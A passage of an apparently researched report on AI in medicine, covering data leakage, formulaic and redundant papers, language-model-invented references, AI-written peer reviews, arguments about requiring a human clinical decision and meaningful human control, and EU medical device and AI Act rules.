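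The team found unusual patterns that raise doubts but don't prove that anyone fabricated the data. The usual tests would not reveal fabrication, because testing a model on a held-back part of an invented dataset measures only how well it predicts data from invented patients.

### Data leakage

Real data can also give a false result. Data leakage occurs when information from the test set reaches the model during training, so the test no longer shows how well the model would work on new patients.

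Suppose researchers have brain scans from 200 people, half of them with Alzheimer's disease, and save ten images from each scan. They train a program on 1,600 of the 2,000 images, picked at random, and test it on the other 400. Nearly everyone then has images in both sets. Without learning any signs of Alzheimer's, the program could recognise the shape of a person's skull in a test image and copy the diagnosis from that person's training images.

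| How the researchers split the images | Test images of people also in the training set | Program's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Practically all 400 | 100% |
| By person (160 for training, 40 for testing) | None | 50% |

The 50% is the accuracy a new patient would get, no better than tossing a coin. A real model would also learn something about the disease, so the gap would be smaller. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis* cites an experiment in which accuracy was 94% when researchers split the images at random and 66% when they split the same data by person. Only 2 of the 44 studies in that review met all three of its criteria for credible results.

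Leakage can also happen before training starts. Suppose a team measures 20,000 genes in pregnant women's blood to predict premature birth, and keeps the genes that differ between women who gave birth early and those who didn't. Even if no gene were related to premature birth, about 200 would pass a 1% significance threshold by chance. If the team selected them using all the women, including those in the test set, the genes will seem to predict outcomes in the test set too. *Machine learning for the prediction of spontaneous preterm birth* concludes that a published blood test probably had this fault. A peer reviewer had to point out the same mistake in the paper's own attempt to validate the blood test.

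In other cases, the model's input data already contains the answer it is supposed to predict. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* describes models that "predict" kidney disease from the same laboratory results that doctors use to define it.

In 2023, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, collected reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. Their list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by mid-2024, according to *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026). The list includes only errors that somebody looked for and found, so it can't show what share of all papers have the problem. Some kinds of leakage matter much more than others. In tests on 2,047 datasets, choosing between models by their test scores raised the area under the curve by about 0.04, while some textbook errors made almost no difference.

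Researchers who know about leakage can still underestimate it. *Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, an October 2026 study of brain tumour scans, corrects its first submission, which had put the effect of leakage at less than half a percentage point. After a better search for duplicate images and images from the same patient, the researchers found that leakage had inflated accuracy by 3 to 8 points. Accuracy barely changed on test images with no such link to the training set.

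### Formulaic papers

The US government's National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) interviews and examines thousands of people in each two-year round and publishes the results for anyone to use. Free software can download the data and run a standard analysis, and a language model can help write it up. A researcher can therefore pick one factor and one disease, test whether they are correlated, and quickly produce a paper.

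To count formulaic papers, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, searched for titles that included NHANES and words such as "association", then screened the results by hand for studies linking a single factor to a health condition. They found 341. About four a year appeared between 2014 and 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October. The search will have missed papers with differently worded titles.

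Many of the results may be flukes. If researchers test 100 factors that have nothing to do with depression, about five will pass the usual threshold for statistical significance. When different teams publish those five separately, readers can't see the 95 that failed. Suchak and colleagues took 28 papers that each linked a different factor to depression and corrected for the number of tests. Only 13 links remained significant. The other 15 aren't necessarily false, since the correction is strict. But it accounted for only 28 tests, and researchers had probably tried many more.

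In *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* (Maupin, Suchak and colleagues, 2025), the same group looked for papers that repeated an analysis of the same factor and disease using NHANES data. They found 411, including six in one year on the link between a diet and lifestyle score and kidney disease. The number rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. The researchers matched titles by computer before checking them by hand, and they searched for factors already popular with paper mills, companies that sell authorship of mass-produced papers. We therefore can't use their count to estimate the rate of redundant papers in NHANES research in general.

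The problem extends beyond one survey. *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026) identified nine health datasets with suspicious growth in the number of papers using them. In 2025, 23,005 papers used these datasets, 11,577 more than forecast from earlier trends. The size of that excess depends on the forecast, and it includes sound papers as well as poor ones.

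These counts don't measure how much of the growth AI caused. The rise in NHANES papers began in 2022, and ChatGPT came out at the end of that November, so chatbots can't have started it. But they do make it easier to keep producing such papers. Maupin and colleagues used language models to turn published papers into three "new" ones, spending about two hours on each. A leading plagiarism checker gave none of the three a score that would normally worry an editor.

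Suchak and colleagues suggest requiring researchers to register before using the data, as UK Biobank does. But UK Biobank is one of Spick's nine datasets, so registration alone is probably not enough. NCHS (2026), the agency that runs NHANES, will keep its data open, as US law requires by default. It leaves the integrity of analyses to researchers and journals, but has told editors what to check, such as whether a paper weights the sample to represent the US population.

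### Invented references

Language models can put invented statements into research papers as well as into their answers to doctors, and invented references are the easiest of these to count. Some come from uses of AI that seem harmless. The Chinese news article *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) describes a commentary on the ageing brain that the journal PNAS retracted in July 2026. The commentary's authors had asked Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed numbers, which identify papers in a medical database, into formatted references. They didn't check the results, and most of the references were to papers that don't exist.

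Two large audits counted invented references by different methods: *Fabricated citations*, a letter to The Lancet (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), and *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

| | Topaz and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2.5 million from PubMed Central, an archive of medical papers | 2.5 million from four archives, including a 10% sample of PubMed Central |
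| Method | Checked references that had a PubMed number and counted those that no database contained | Counted titles that no database contained and subtracted the rate from before ChatGPT |
| Invented references in PubMed Central | 4,046 in just over three years | About 8,140 in August 2025 alone |
| Main weakness | Misses invented references without a PubMed number | Counts anything else that made titles harder to find |

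Zhao and colleagues' estimate of invented references for one month is twice what Topaz and colleagues found in three years. Topaz and colleagues' count of 4,046 is best read as a minimum, because they left out the 23% of references that had no PubMed number, many of the invented references probably belong to that group, and they never measured how many their method missed. The count also probably includes about 360 false alarms, since three reviewers checked a sample of the flagged references and found that 91% were invented. Zhao and colleagues can't tell which individual references are false, but the share of unmatched titles had been steady until late 2022, which makes other explanations for the rise less likely.

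Both audits found a steep increase in invented references from mid-2024. Topaz and colleagues found at least one in 1 in 2,828 papers in 2023, 1 in 458 in 2025, and 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. They couldn't establish the cause in any particular paper, and fraud is another possible explanation.

Editors disagree about what to do with papers that contain fabricated references. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that publishers had taken no action on over 98% of them. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of leading medical journals, want journals to retract every one. Topaz would retract only those whose conclusions depend on the invented references and correct the rest, since 91% of the papers had only one or two such references. In one extreme case, 18 of 30 references appeared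 to be invented.

Anyone can detect an invented reference by looking it up. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, thinks real references cited for claims they don't support are a bigger problem. Neither audit could detect those.

### AI in peer review

Reviewers let many invented references through. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology papers from their first online version to journal publication, and 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. Peer review was already far from thorough before chatbots. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* cites an experiment in which researchers planted nine significant errors in reports of trials, and reviewers found three on average.

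Some peer reviewers now have AI write their reviews. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (Shen and Wang, 2026) estimates how many, using a detector trained on reviews from 2021, before ChatGPT, and on reviews written by a language model. Among reviews from the journal Nature Communications, the detector flagged 1 of 635 from 2022–2023 and 50 of 406 (12%) from 2025. The first figure suggests that it rarely mistakes a person's writing for AI. But it was trained on the output of a single model, so it may miss reviews written by others, and it can't reliably identify reviews that a person wrote and AI polished.

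A different detector gave a lower figure for cancer research. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, found AI text in 4.8% of reviewers' comments at ten journals in 2024. Their detector can't distinguish a review that AI wrote from one that AI translated or edited. The journals banned reviewers from using AI in late 2023. The number of flagged comments fell from 46 to 34 that quarter, then started to rise again.

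An AI-written peer review isn't necessarily bad. Evanko and Di Natale found only a slight association between AI text in a review and lower ratings of that review. A program could check every reference and sum, which few human reviewers have time to do. But if a reviewer hasn't read the paper, an editor who thinks she has two expert opinions may have only one. If authors and reviewers use similar models, the reviewer's model may miss mistakes that the author's model made.

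### How false findings return to the clinic

A systematic review combines the good studies on a question so that a single bad study doesn't mislead doctors, but this works poorly when many of the studies share a fault. One such review reported that brain scans predict the success of depression treatment better than ordinary clinical information does. In *Data leakage in machine learning studies creep into meta-analytic estimates*, van de Mortel and van Wingen (2025) argue that the review's estimates were inflated because some of the studies had data leakage, meaning that information from the test data was used to train the model.

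Papers that reuse the same data cause a similar problem. Suppose six papers analyse the same 5,000 people in NHANES, and a reviewer combines them as if they were separate studies. The review then appears to cover 30,000 people, and the plausible range for the result shrinks by a factor of about 2.4 (√6), even though the papers add no new participants.

In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Chang Xu and colleagues (2025) found 847 systematic reviews that had included data from trials later retracted. When they removed those trials and recalculated, 16% of the combined results gained or lost statistical significance and 8.4% changed direction. Reviews with distorted conclusions had informed 157 clinical guidelines. Most of these trials had nothing to do with AI, but AI-made papers could distort reviews and guidelines in the same way. Topaz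 and colleagues found that review articles had a 57% higher rate of invented references than other papers.

Retrieval tools can bring a paper's claim straight to a doctor without any committee having weighed it. These tools are good at avoiding invented references. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, all 47 of OpenEvidence's references were real, while 13 of DeepSeek's 39 were invented. But a real reference can be to a bad paper. Maupin and colleagues found three NHANES papers that linked low vitamin D to depression, and a more careful analysis in which the link disappeared after allowing for diet and access to food. The three papers together had 30 citations, and the more careful analysis had 2. A tool that favoured the most common or most cited answer would give the wrong answer here.

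An AI tool may also fail to flag retracted papers. In *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, Thelwall and colleagues (2025) asked a small version of GPT-4o to assess 217 papers that journals had retracted or that had raised other serious concerns. They repeated each request 30 times, and none of the 6,510 answers mentioned the retractions or concerns. A retrieval tool could check each paper against a list of retractions before citing it, but that would not catch bad papers that nobody has retracted.

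### Producing more and understanding less

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argue that AI could harm science even if it made no mistakes. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024) describes four ways scientists hope to use AI: summarising the literature, standing in for human participants, analysing datasets too large for people to analyse themselves, and judging papers. They argue that each use can make scientists think they understand more than they do.

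AI may lead researchers to overestimate what they understand, because people easily mistake knowledge they can look up for knowledge they have. A researcher whose model predicts kidney failure accurately may feel that she understands it. Scientists may also drift towards questions that suit AI without noticing the ones they have dropped. They can use data from a survey like NHANES to check in an afternoon whether vitamin D and depression go together, but they have to recruit patients with depression and follow them for months to find out whether vitamin D helps. Messeri and Crockett also warn that scientists may treat AI as neutral, although its training data reflect particular people's choices. If most laboratories use the same few tools, fewer people will be able to notice what those tools miss.

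*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 41.3 million papers, provides some evidence that AI narrows the range of topics scientists study. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but research that used AI covered a range of topics about 4.6% narrower. The study can't show that AI caused either difference, because ambitious scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools. It also didn't measure understanding.

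One reply is that scientists have always relied on things they don't fully understand, including statistical software and colleagues in other fields. The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that an opaque model can still help people understand a disease if independent evidence connects what the model has learned to the disease. The physicist Mario Krenn and colleagues add that AI can point scientists to surprising patterns for them to explain. Medicine can also benefit from a treatment before anyone understands it, as Alex John London argued about aspirin.

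These replies work best when somebody follows up on them. A colleague in another field can say that a question makes no sense, whereas a chatbot may just write the code. Maupin and colleagues worry about researchers who use AI instead of such a colleague and find significant results that they don't know the field well enough to interpret. Messeri and Crockett's warning fits the NHANES papers well, but nobody has yet shown that scientists in general understand less because of AI.

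### Gains tested outside the computer

Researchers have also tested AI's results in laboratories and in patients. In *De novo designed proteins neutralize lethal snake venom toxins*, Vázquez Torres and colleagues (2025) used AI to design new proteins that would stick to toxins from cobras and related snakes. They made the proteins and gave them to mice along with a lethal dose of toxin, and most or all of the mice in each group survived. Existing antivenoms come from the blood of immunised animals and work poorly against some of these toxins.

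*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (2025) reports a trial of rentosertib in 71 people with a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine had used AI to choose the protein to target and to design the drug. After 12 weeks, the amount of air patients could breathe out had risen by an average of 98 ml in those taking 60 mg once a day and fallen by an average of 20 ml in those taking a placebo. Each of these groups had fewer than 20 patients, so a larger trial is needed to confirm the benefit.

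In both cases the test didn't depend on the model that made the prediction. A protein that doesn't stick to the toxin fails the test, however convincing the design looked. The formulaic papers lack any such test, because they report a pattern found in one dataset without checking for it in other data.

### What researchers now have to do

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many journals follow, doesn't allow AI to be listed as an author, because software can't take responsibility for the work. Human authors are responsible for the whole paper, including anything AI wrote, and must disclose how they used AI. Reviewers must not upload a manuscript to a tool that may not keep it confidential. The January 2026 version of the recommendations also expects journals to give reviewers explicit guidance on AI.

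Few authors report using AI. In *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues found that authors declared it for only 2.7% of 82,829 manuscripts sent to the JAMA group of journals, even though the journals ask every author. AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues (2026) reported a figure of 5.7% for the BMJ's journals in *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals*. Using a detector, Evanko and Di Natale found AI text in 23% of abstracts sent to the cancer journals in 2024. Differences between the journals' fields are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Authors may fear that editors will think less of a paper if they declare using AI.

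Reporting guidelines list what a paper must contain. CONSORT, the guideline for randomised trials, was last updated in 2025. Under its extension for trials of AI, researchers should state which version of the software they tested, how people used its output, what expertise those people needed, and what errors the software made. Under TRIPOD+AI (2024), which covers prediction models, they should state where the data came from, which would have been hard to do for the stroke and diabetes papers. Readers can spot leakage more easily if a paper explains how the researchers split their data, though a guideline can't prevent it. Journals don't always enforce these guidelines. In a study of 463 trial abstracts from five leading journals, the abstracts included only 67% of what CONSORT requires.

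In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency jointly published ten non-binding principles for using AI to develop medicines. Under the principles, companies should define exactly what a model is for, document where its data came from, involve people with the right expertise, and keep checking the model while it is in use. They should also test a model more where an error would do more harm.

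The FDA had explained how to judge that risk in draft guidance a year earlier. The risk depends on how much a decision relies on the model and on what happens if the decision is wrong. In one of the guidance's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a company wants a model to decide which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of staying in hospital for observation. Both factors make the risk high, so the company would need strong evidence that the model works. The guidance doesn't cover AI that only searches for promising new drugs, which still have to go through laboratory tests and trials before doctors can prescribe them.

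## Why should a human being make the decision?

A human check can make results worse when the software is more accurate than the person checking it, so accuracy alone can't justify having a person decide every case. Doctors' organisations and religious bodies still want a person to decide. The World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) calls for a licensed physician to review AI output and have final authority over it before it affects care. The Vatican's note *Antiqua et nova* (2025) holds that people should never delegate treatment decisions to AI. The main arguments concern safety, responsibility, and the patient's values and dignity. They support different kinds of human involvement, not all of which require a doctor to approve each case.

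### Safety

The argument from safety is that medical software makes mistakes and a clinician can catch some of them. If the mistakes she catches would have done more harm than the ones she introduces, patients are safer when she decides.

That last premise depends on evidence, and it is false for some systems. The physicians who used CORA, the tool for skin disease, would have been right more often if they had always accepted its advice. As software improves, the premise will probably be false for more systems, and safety will then be a reason not to have a human make the decision. Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026) defend human control on other grounds in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, but they accept that a doctor fails in her professional duty if she declines, without good reason, to use a tool proven to reduce errors.

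Even then, safety would require people in other roles, though it wouldn't require a doctor to decide each case. Somebody has to notice when the software becomes less accurate, and clinicians have to be able to treat patients when the software stops working. The World Medical Association wants healthcare organisations to prepare for such failures with practice sessions and written back-up plans.

### Responsibility

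When a decision harms a patient, somebody should have to explain it, apologise and accept any blame they deserve. Only someone who understands what they did and why others might object can do this. Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue that AI can't, because it isn't conscious and only imitates moral reasoning. They conclude that if software makes the decision, nobody properly answers for it, a problem philosophers call a responsibility gap.

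Such a gap can open even when many people are involved. *Clinical AI requires living oversight* (Dias Costa, Correia and Nunes, 2026) describes clinicians who blame the algorithm, hospitals that point to their compliance with standards, and developers who blame the user. Each is partly right, but the patient still doesn't find out who is responsible. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, a 2026 interview study, a psychiatrist expected to be liable for following bad AI advice but could not say who would be responsible for the advice itself.

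Some philosophers dispute the premise about machines, but the argument's last step is weaker. A person can answer for what a system does without deciding each case. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, yet we blame him because he chose to drink and then drive. Similarly, a medical director who installs a system, knows its error rate and sets its limits can answer for the harm it does to patients.

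Requiring a doctor's signature can also put the blame on the wrong person if the doctor had no way to spot the error. The World Medical Association says that final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment must always lie with the physician, but it also wants accountability shared according to each party's role. *Islamic ethico-legal perspectives on medical accountability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2024) likewise considers what a medical team, a licensing institution and AI developers might each have to answer for. The moral argument shows that somebody must answer for the system, but that person need not be the treating doctor. A later section covers how courts divide legal liability.

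### The patient's values

Doctors can often offer more than one reasonable treatment, and the best one depends on what the patient cares about. Suppose a singer has throat cancer. Surgery would give her a 60% chance of being alive in five years but would destroy her voice, while radiotherapy would give her a 50% chance and probably save it. A program designed to maximise survival would recommend surgery. But if she would accept the extra risk to keep singing, radiotherapy is the right treatment for her, even though the program made no medical mistake.

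Omeljančiuk and colleagues use the physician and philosopher Edmund Pellegrino's account of clinical judgement, in which a doctor asks what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. AI can help with the first two questions, but they argue that the third needs a person who can combine the medical facts with the patient's values and circumstances. In *Beyond Automation*, Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that knowing what is true doesn't settle what ought to be done.

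An obvious objection is that this argument gives the decision to the singer rather than her doctor. Doctors can misjudge what patients want, and a doctor with a full waiting room may not ask. Software could ask the singer about her work and her fears for as long as she liked, and might learn her wishes better than a doctor who had met her twice. If so, she could make a well-informed choice without a doctor.

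A doctor might still help where a questionnaire would not, for example by noticing that the singer is agreeing to surgery only because her husband wants it. But this is again a claim about who does the job better, and future software may do it well. The argument does establish that a recommendation always contains a judgement about what matters. Somebody chose survival as the program's goal, and the singer needs to know that before she follows its advice.

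### Dignity

The argument from dignity would hold even if software were perfectly accurate, including about what each patient wanted. Illness makes people dependent on others. Respecting a person in that state means giving her the right treatment and also recognising her as a person, which only another person can do. A decision by software alone therefore wrongs her even if it is correct.

Dias Costa and colleagues write that dignity depends on "someone seeing you", and that an accurate result can still fail to honour the patient. Omeljančiuk and colleagues draw on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, for whom responsibility begins in a face-to-face meeting with someone who is suffering. They argue that software can process the signs of pain but can't experience them as a call for help.

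Catholic writers make a similar argument in religious terms. The Vatican warns that replacing the relationship between patients and carers with a machine could make illness lonelier. Its *Statement for the International Congress AI and Medicine* (2025), issued jointly with an international federation of Catholic doctors, adds that medicine supports people in their suffering even when no technology can help them.

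However, a patient may need a person's company and attention without needing that person to make the decision. A nurse can sit with a frightened man, explain his treatment and listen to him while software calculates his dose. Many medical judgements are already made by people who never meet the patient, such as the pathologist who examines a biopsy, and few patients feel insulted by this. A rushed doctor who hardly looks up from the screen also shows the patient little recognition. The argument is therefore weak for technical tasks, but it is much stronger when the decision concerns whether a patient's life is worth prolonging, because that comes close to judging the person.

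### Meaningful human control

"Meaningful human control" is a term from the debate about autonomous weapons, where critics wanted more than a soldier who presses a button when a light comes on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, define it by two conditions, both of which a system must meet:

- **Tracking.** The system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts that bear on them. If those reasons or facts were different, its behaviour would change accordingly.
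- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

Suppose software decides which patients can go home after surgery. Two men have the same test results, but one lives alone and can't climb his stairs. If the software discharges both, it fails to track a reason any good nurse would consider. A program that relies on a shortcut, like the scanner mark in the earlier pneumonia example, also fails to track the right facts, even when its answers are correct.

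Tracing fails when knowledge and responsibility lie with different people. The engineers may know the discharge software's weaknesses but regard its use as the hospital's business, while the surgeons may accept responsibility for their patients but overestimate the software. Nobody then meets both parts of the condition, even though everyone means well.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists could still be under control if it had its own lane. Similarly, a hospital could bar an automatic fluid pump from treating anyone with heart failure. Control also doesn't guarantee good care. A hospital could have full control of a system it had set up to save money by sending patients home too early.

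Medical writers often use the term "meaningful human control" without defining it. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health* (Hille, Hummel and Braun, 2023) reviewed 42 publications and found that 28 gave the concept only a paragraph or two. It concluded that healthcare did not yet have a robust version of the concept, and pointed out that individual preferences matter far more in medicine than in the debate about weapons. Omeljančiuk and colleagues have since proposed a version for medicine that is stricter than the original. In their version, clinical judgement comes first, nobody forces clinicians to automate, and clinicians keep their authority over decisions.

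### A hundred reports an hour

Suppose software writes reports on chest X-rays and a radiologist approves 100 of them an hour. She has 36 seconds to open each image, check the report and sign it. She might notice that a report describes the wrong lung, but she doesn't have time to compare the image with earlier ones or read the patient's notes.

We can apply the tracking condition by asking whether the outcome would change if a patient's situation were different. If a patient's history of cancer made a faint shadow more worrying, the radiologist would probably not find out in time. The outcome therefore depends on little more than what the software already takes into account. That may be enough for a simple task, but her approval adds almost nothing.

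The radiologist knows that people will blame her if a signed report is wrong, but she doesn't meet the tracing condition unless she also knows how often the software fails, and for which patients. The head of the department might meet it if he has tested the software on the hospital's own patients, decided which X-rays it may report, and accepted responsibility for the results. The system could then be under meaningful human control because of him, rather than because of her signatures. If nobody in his position has done this, her signatures only hide a responsibility gap.

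The hospital could instead choose the ten reports most likely to be wrong and give the radiologist six minutes for each. The head of department would then openly take responsibility for the other 90.

The radiologist has a duty too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that users should check whether such a system lets them do what they ought to do, much as a pilot checks a plane before take-off. If she can't read the reports properly at this pace, she should say so before she starts signing. Designers should make such checks possible.

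### The cost of requiring a human decision

Suppose 100,000 people attend a screening programme and 2,000 of them have the disease. The software alone would find 90% of the cases, while doctors who use it and make the final decision would find 85%, with the same number of false alarms. Requiring a human decision would therefore leave 100 more people with an undetected disease. If each decision takes a minute, it would also take nearly 1,700 hours, about a year of one doctor's work, that could have gone to patients who needed care.

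Someone who supports the requirement on grounds of dignity or responsibility has to explain what those 100 people gained from it. A doctor they never met looked at their results for a minute, which gave them little recognition. Tambone and colleagues discuss when patients can reasonably expect their doctors to use a proven AI ability. If patients can expect doctors to use the software, they can also object when a doctor's involvement makes its results worse.

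The example assumes that the programme knows both detection rates, but hospitals seldom know them. The software's detection rate could also fall without anyone noticing, and one fault could affect every patient. These are good reasons to test and monitor the software, and to have a human make the decision until the evidence is strong, but they don't justify requiring a human decision permanently.

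Professional bodies have expertise on this question, but they also have a stake in the answer. In June 2026, the American Medical Association adopted policies to keep AI under physicians' oversight (Physicians Practice, *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight*, 2026). Such rules protect doctors' authority and work, which is a reason to ask for evidence that the rules benefit patients, though it doesn't make the arguments for them wrong.

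### Refusing the AI, or refusing the doctor

A patient can generally refuse a treatment for any reason, but has less say over how doctors reach their conclusions. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement*, which discusses British practice, finds it unclear whether a patient could stop a laboratory from using AI to analyse a tissue sample.

Patients disagree about how much say they should have over a doctor's use of AI. Focus group members in *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, a 2021 study, wanted to be able to opt out of AI and dispute its recommendations. But a patient interviewed for *Expectations and attitudes towards medical artificial intelligence*, a study of stroke care, said that nobody asks patients whether the doctor may use a computer or what she may read. Both studies collected opinions from small groups, so they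 can't show how common either view is.

In *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026) distinguish between two requests a patient might make. One is to keep AI out of her care, perhaps because a language model would send her records to an outside company. The other is for the hospital to provide a separate service without AI. They give the first request considerable weight but consider the second weaker, because a separate service takes staff and money from other patients. They advise doctors to ask what exactly the patient objects to. If she is worried about her records, she might accept a program that runs on the hospital's own computers. A patient whose ethnic group hardly appears in the training data may also have a sound medical reason to refuse.

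The World Medical Association supports a right to refuse AI and ask for a human-only assessment "where feasible". Even if this right remains in place, it could become worthless if clinicians lose the skill to work without AI. Some respondents to *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, a 2025 pilot survey, asked what would happen once no human could do the task well. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* argues that a right to refuse is meaningful only if patients have a reasonable alternative. If 2% of a clinic's 10,000 patients refused AI each year, the clinic would need someone able to read 200 scans without it, and that person would have to read enough other scans to stay in practice.

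A patient might also not want a doctor involved. A man with symptoms of a sexually transmitted infection might be too embarrassed to tell a doctor, or a woman might have read that the software does better when doctors don't change its answers. An adult who can make her own decisions may decline to see a doctor, and if she reads the software's advice and acts on it, a human being has still made the decision.

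It is different when a patient asks the hospital to prescribe a drug on the software's recommendation alone, because the hospital is responsible for the result. It could reasonably refuse if it hadn't tested the software without a doctor. If good evidence showed that a doctor's involvement made patients like her worse off, it would be hard to justify insisting on a doctor for the sake of her dignity. The Vatican's rule against delegating treatment decisions has no exception for patients who ask for it.

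### An eye-screening machine

The autonomous system described at the start of this report examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. In its trial, it missed about 13 in every 100 people who had this damage. Whether that is safe enough depends on what would happen without the system. If a specialist would read the photographs promptly and miss fewer cases, the clinic should use the specialist. But if patients would wait a year for a specialist or never see one, the system will probably save some people's sight.

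The other arguments give little reason for a person to read each photograph. The machine is used only to decide who should see an eye doctor, so patients can still discuss their values with the doctor before any treatment. Grading a photograph also doesn't involve judging the patient. Somebody must still answer for the machine and know what it can't detect. If it detects only diabetic damage, for example, staff have to tell patients that a clear result doesn't rule out other eye diseases.

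The World Medical Association's statement allows AI to work independently on specific, well-defined tasks under human accountability, which fits the machine well. But it also requires a physician to review all AI output before it affects care, which would rule the machine out.

### A recommendation to stop intensive care

A man of 60 is unconscious on a ventilator. Software estimates that he has a 95% chance of dying in hospital whatever the staff do, and recommends stopping treatment. All four arguments support having a human make this decision.

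The estimate may be wrong in a way that is hard to detect. Doctors may have stopped treatment early for past patients like him. If so, those patients died, and a program trained on their records would predict that such patients rarely survive. Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't settle whether a 5% chance is worth more weeks on a ventilator. He might have wanted every chance, or dreaded surviving with severe brain damage. His family can tell the doctors what he said about this. *Ethical and legal considerations in healthcare AI* says that AI used in such decisions must respect the patient's values, and that clinicians will remain critical to making the decisions.

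Someone must also answer for a decision that nobody can reverse, and the family should hear it from a person they can question. Pope Leo XIV has said that the more fragile a life is, the greater the responsibility of those who care for it, according to Catholic News Service's *Pope asks for extra care when using AI in medicine* (2025). The Vatican rejects using AI to decide who gets treatment if the choice is based mainly on economic factors. The family may well suspect that it was if the hospital is short of beds.

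The doctors shouldn't ignore the estimate, though. If the software's estimates have proved accurate in similar patients, this one could keep the doctors from prolonging a painful death out of false hope, or from giving up too soon on someone with a better chance. But the software's recommendation to stop treatment depends on a threshold that somebody chose, perhaps a 90% risk of death. It would be better for the software to report the estimate and its uncertainty, and leave the recommendation to people who can find out what the man would have wanted.

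### A clinic with no doctor

In a remote village, a health worker with a few months' training uses software on a tablet to decide how to treat a feverish child. The nearest doctor is six hours away. If a physician had to review the software's advice, the child would get only the care the health worker could give alone. The software can therefore be fairly compared only with the care the child would otherwise get, and it may still save lives here even if it is worse than a good doctor.

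The Vatican hopes that AI will bring good care to isolated people. That hope is compatible with its ban on delegating treatment decisions if the software only advises and the health worker and the child's parents decide. But a health worker who can't tell good advice from bad is in much the same position as the radiologist with 36 seconds per report, and calling her the decision-maker would satisfy the ban without protecting the child.

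Meaningful human control would depend mostly on people outside the village. A senior doctor in the regional health service could test the software in similar clinics, limit it to common illnesses, review what happens to the patients and accept responsibility for the results. The software would have to account for local facts, such as which antibiotics the clinic has and whether the family can afford the journey to a hospital. It should also indicate when the health worker should phone a doctor.

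It is uncertain how much such a system would help. The Kenyan trial described earlier didn't show a clear benefit to patients, and its clinics had clinical officers with three years' training, who could recognise some bad advice. The Vatican warns that AI could reinforce a "medicine for the rich", and a government that has put software in its villages may feel less pressure to send doctors there. These concerns are a reason to keep training doctors for the villages, but they don't justify withholding effective software from a child who is ill now.

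## What does European law require?

The European Union's AI Act requires that competent people be able to oversee a medical AI system, but EU law does not require a doctor to approve each result. This approach is closer to the idea of meaningful human control described in the previous section. The Act's oversight rules don't apply to medical devices until August 2028. Until then, European patients depend mainly on medical device rules, data protection law and their own country's laws.

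Suppose a company sells a program that marks signs of pneumonia, a collapsed lung or a tumour on chest X-rays, and a hospital installs it. At night, a junior doctor on a busy ward looks at a marked X-ray and decides what to do before any radiologist has seen it.

### When software is a medical device

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, predicting or treating disease. The X-ray program is a device because the company sells it for finding disease. A program that only stores X-rays and sends them between computers is not a device, and neither is a general chatbot whose maker doesn't offer it for medical use, even if doctors consult it.

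The regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally at least class IIa. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm, and in class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. Manufacturers of devices in class IIa or above need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices before sale. The X-ray program therefore needs a certificate, and it probably belongs above class IIa because a missed collapsed lung can kill.

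### When the AI Act makes it high-risk

The AI Act, passed in 2024, applies its strictest requirements to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example. An AI system that is itself a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment. The X-ray program is high-risk under this rule.

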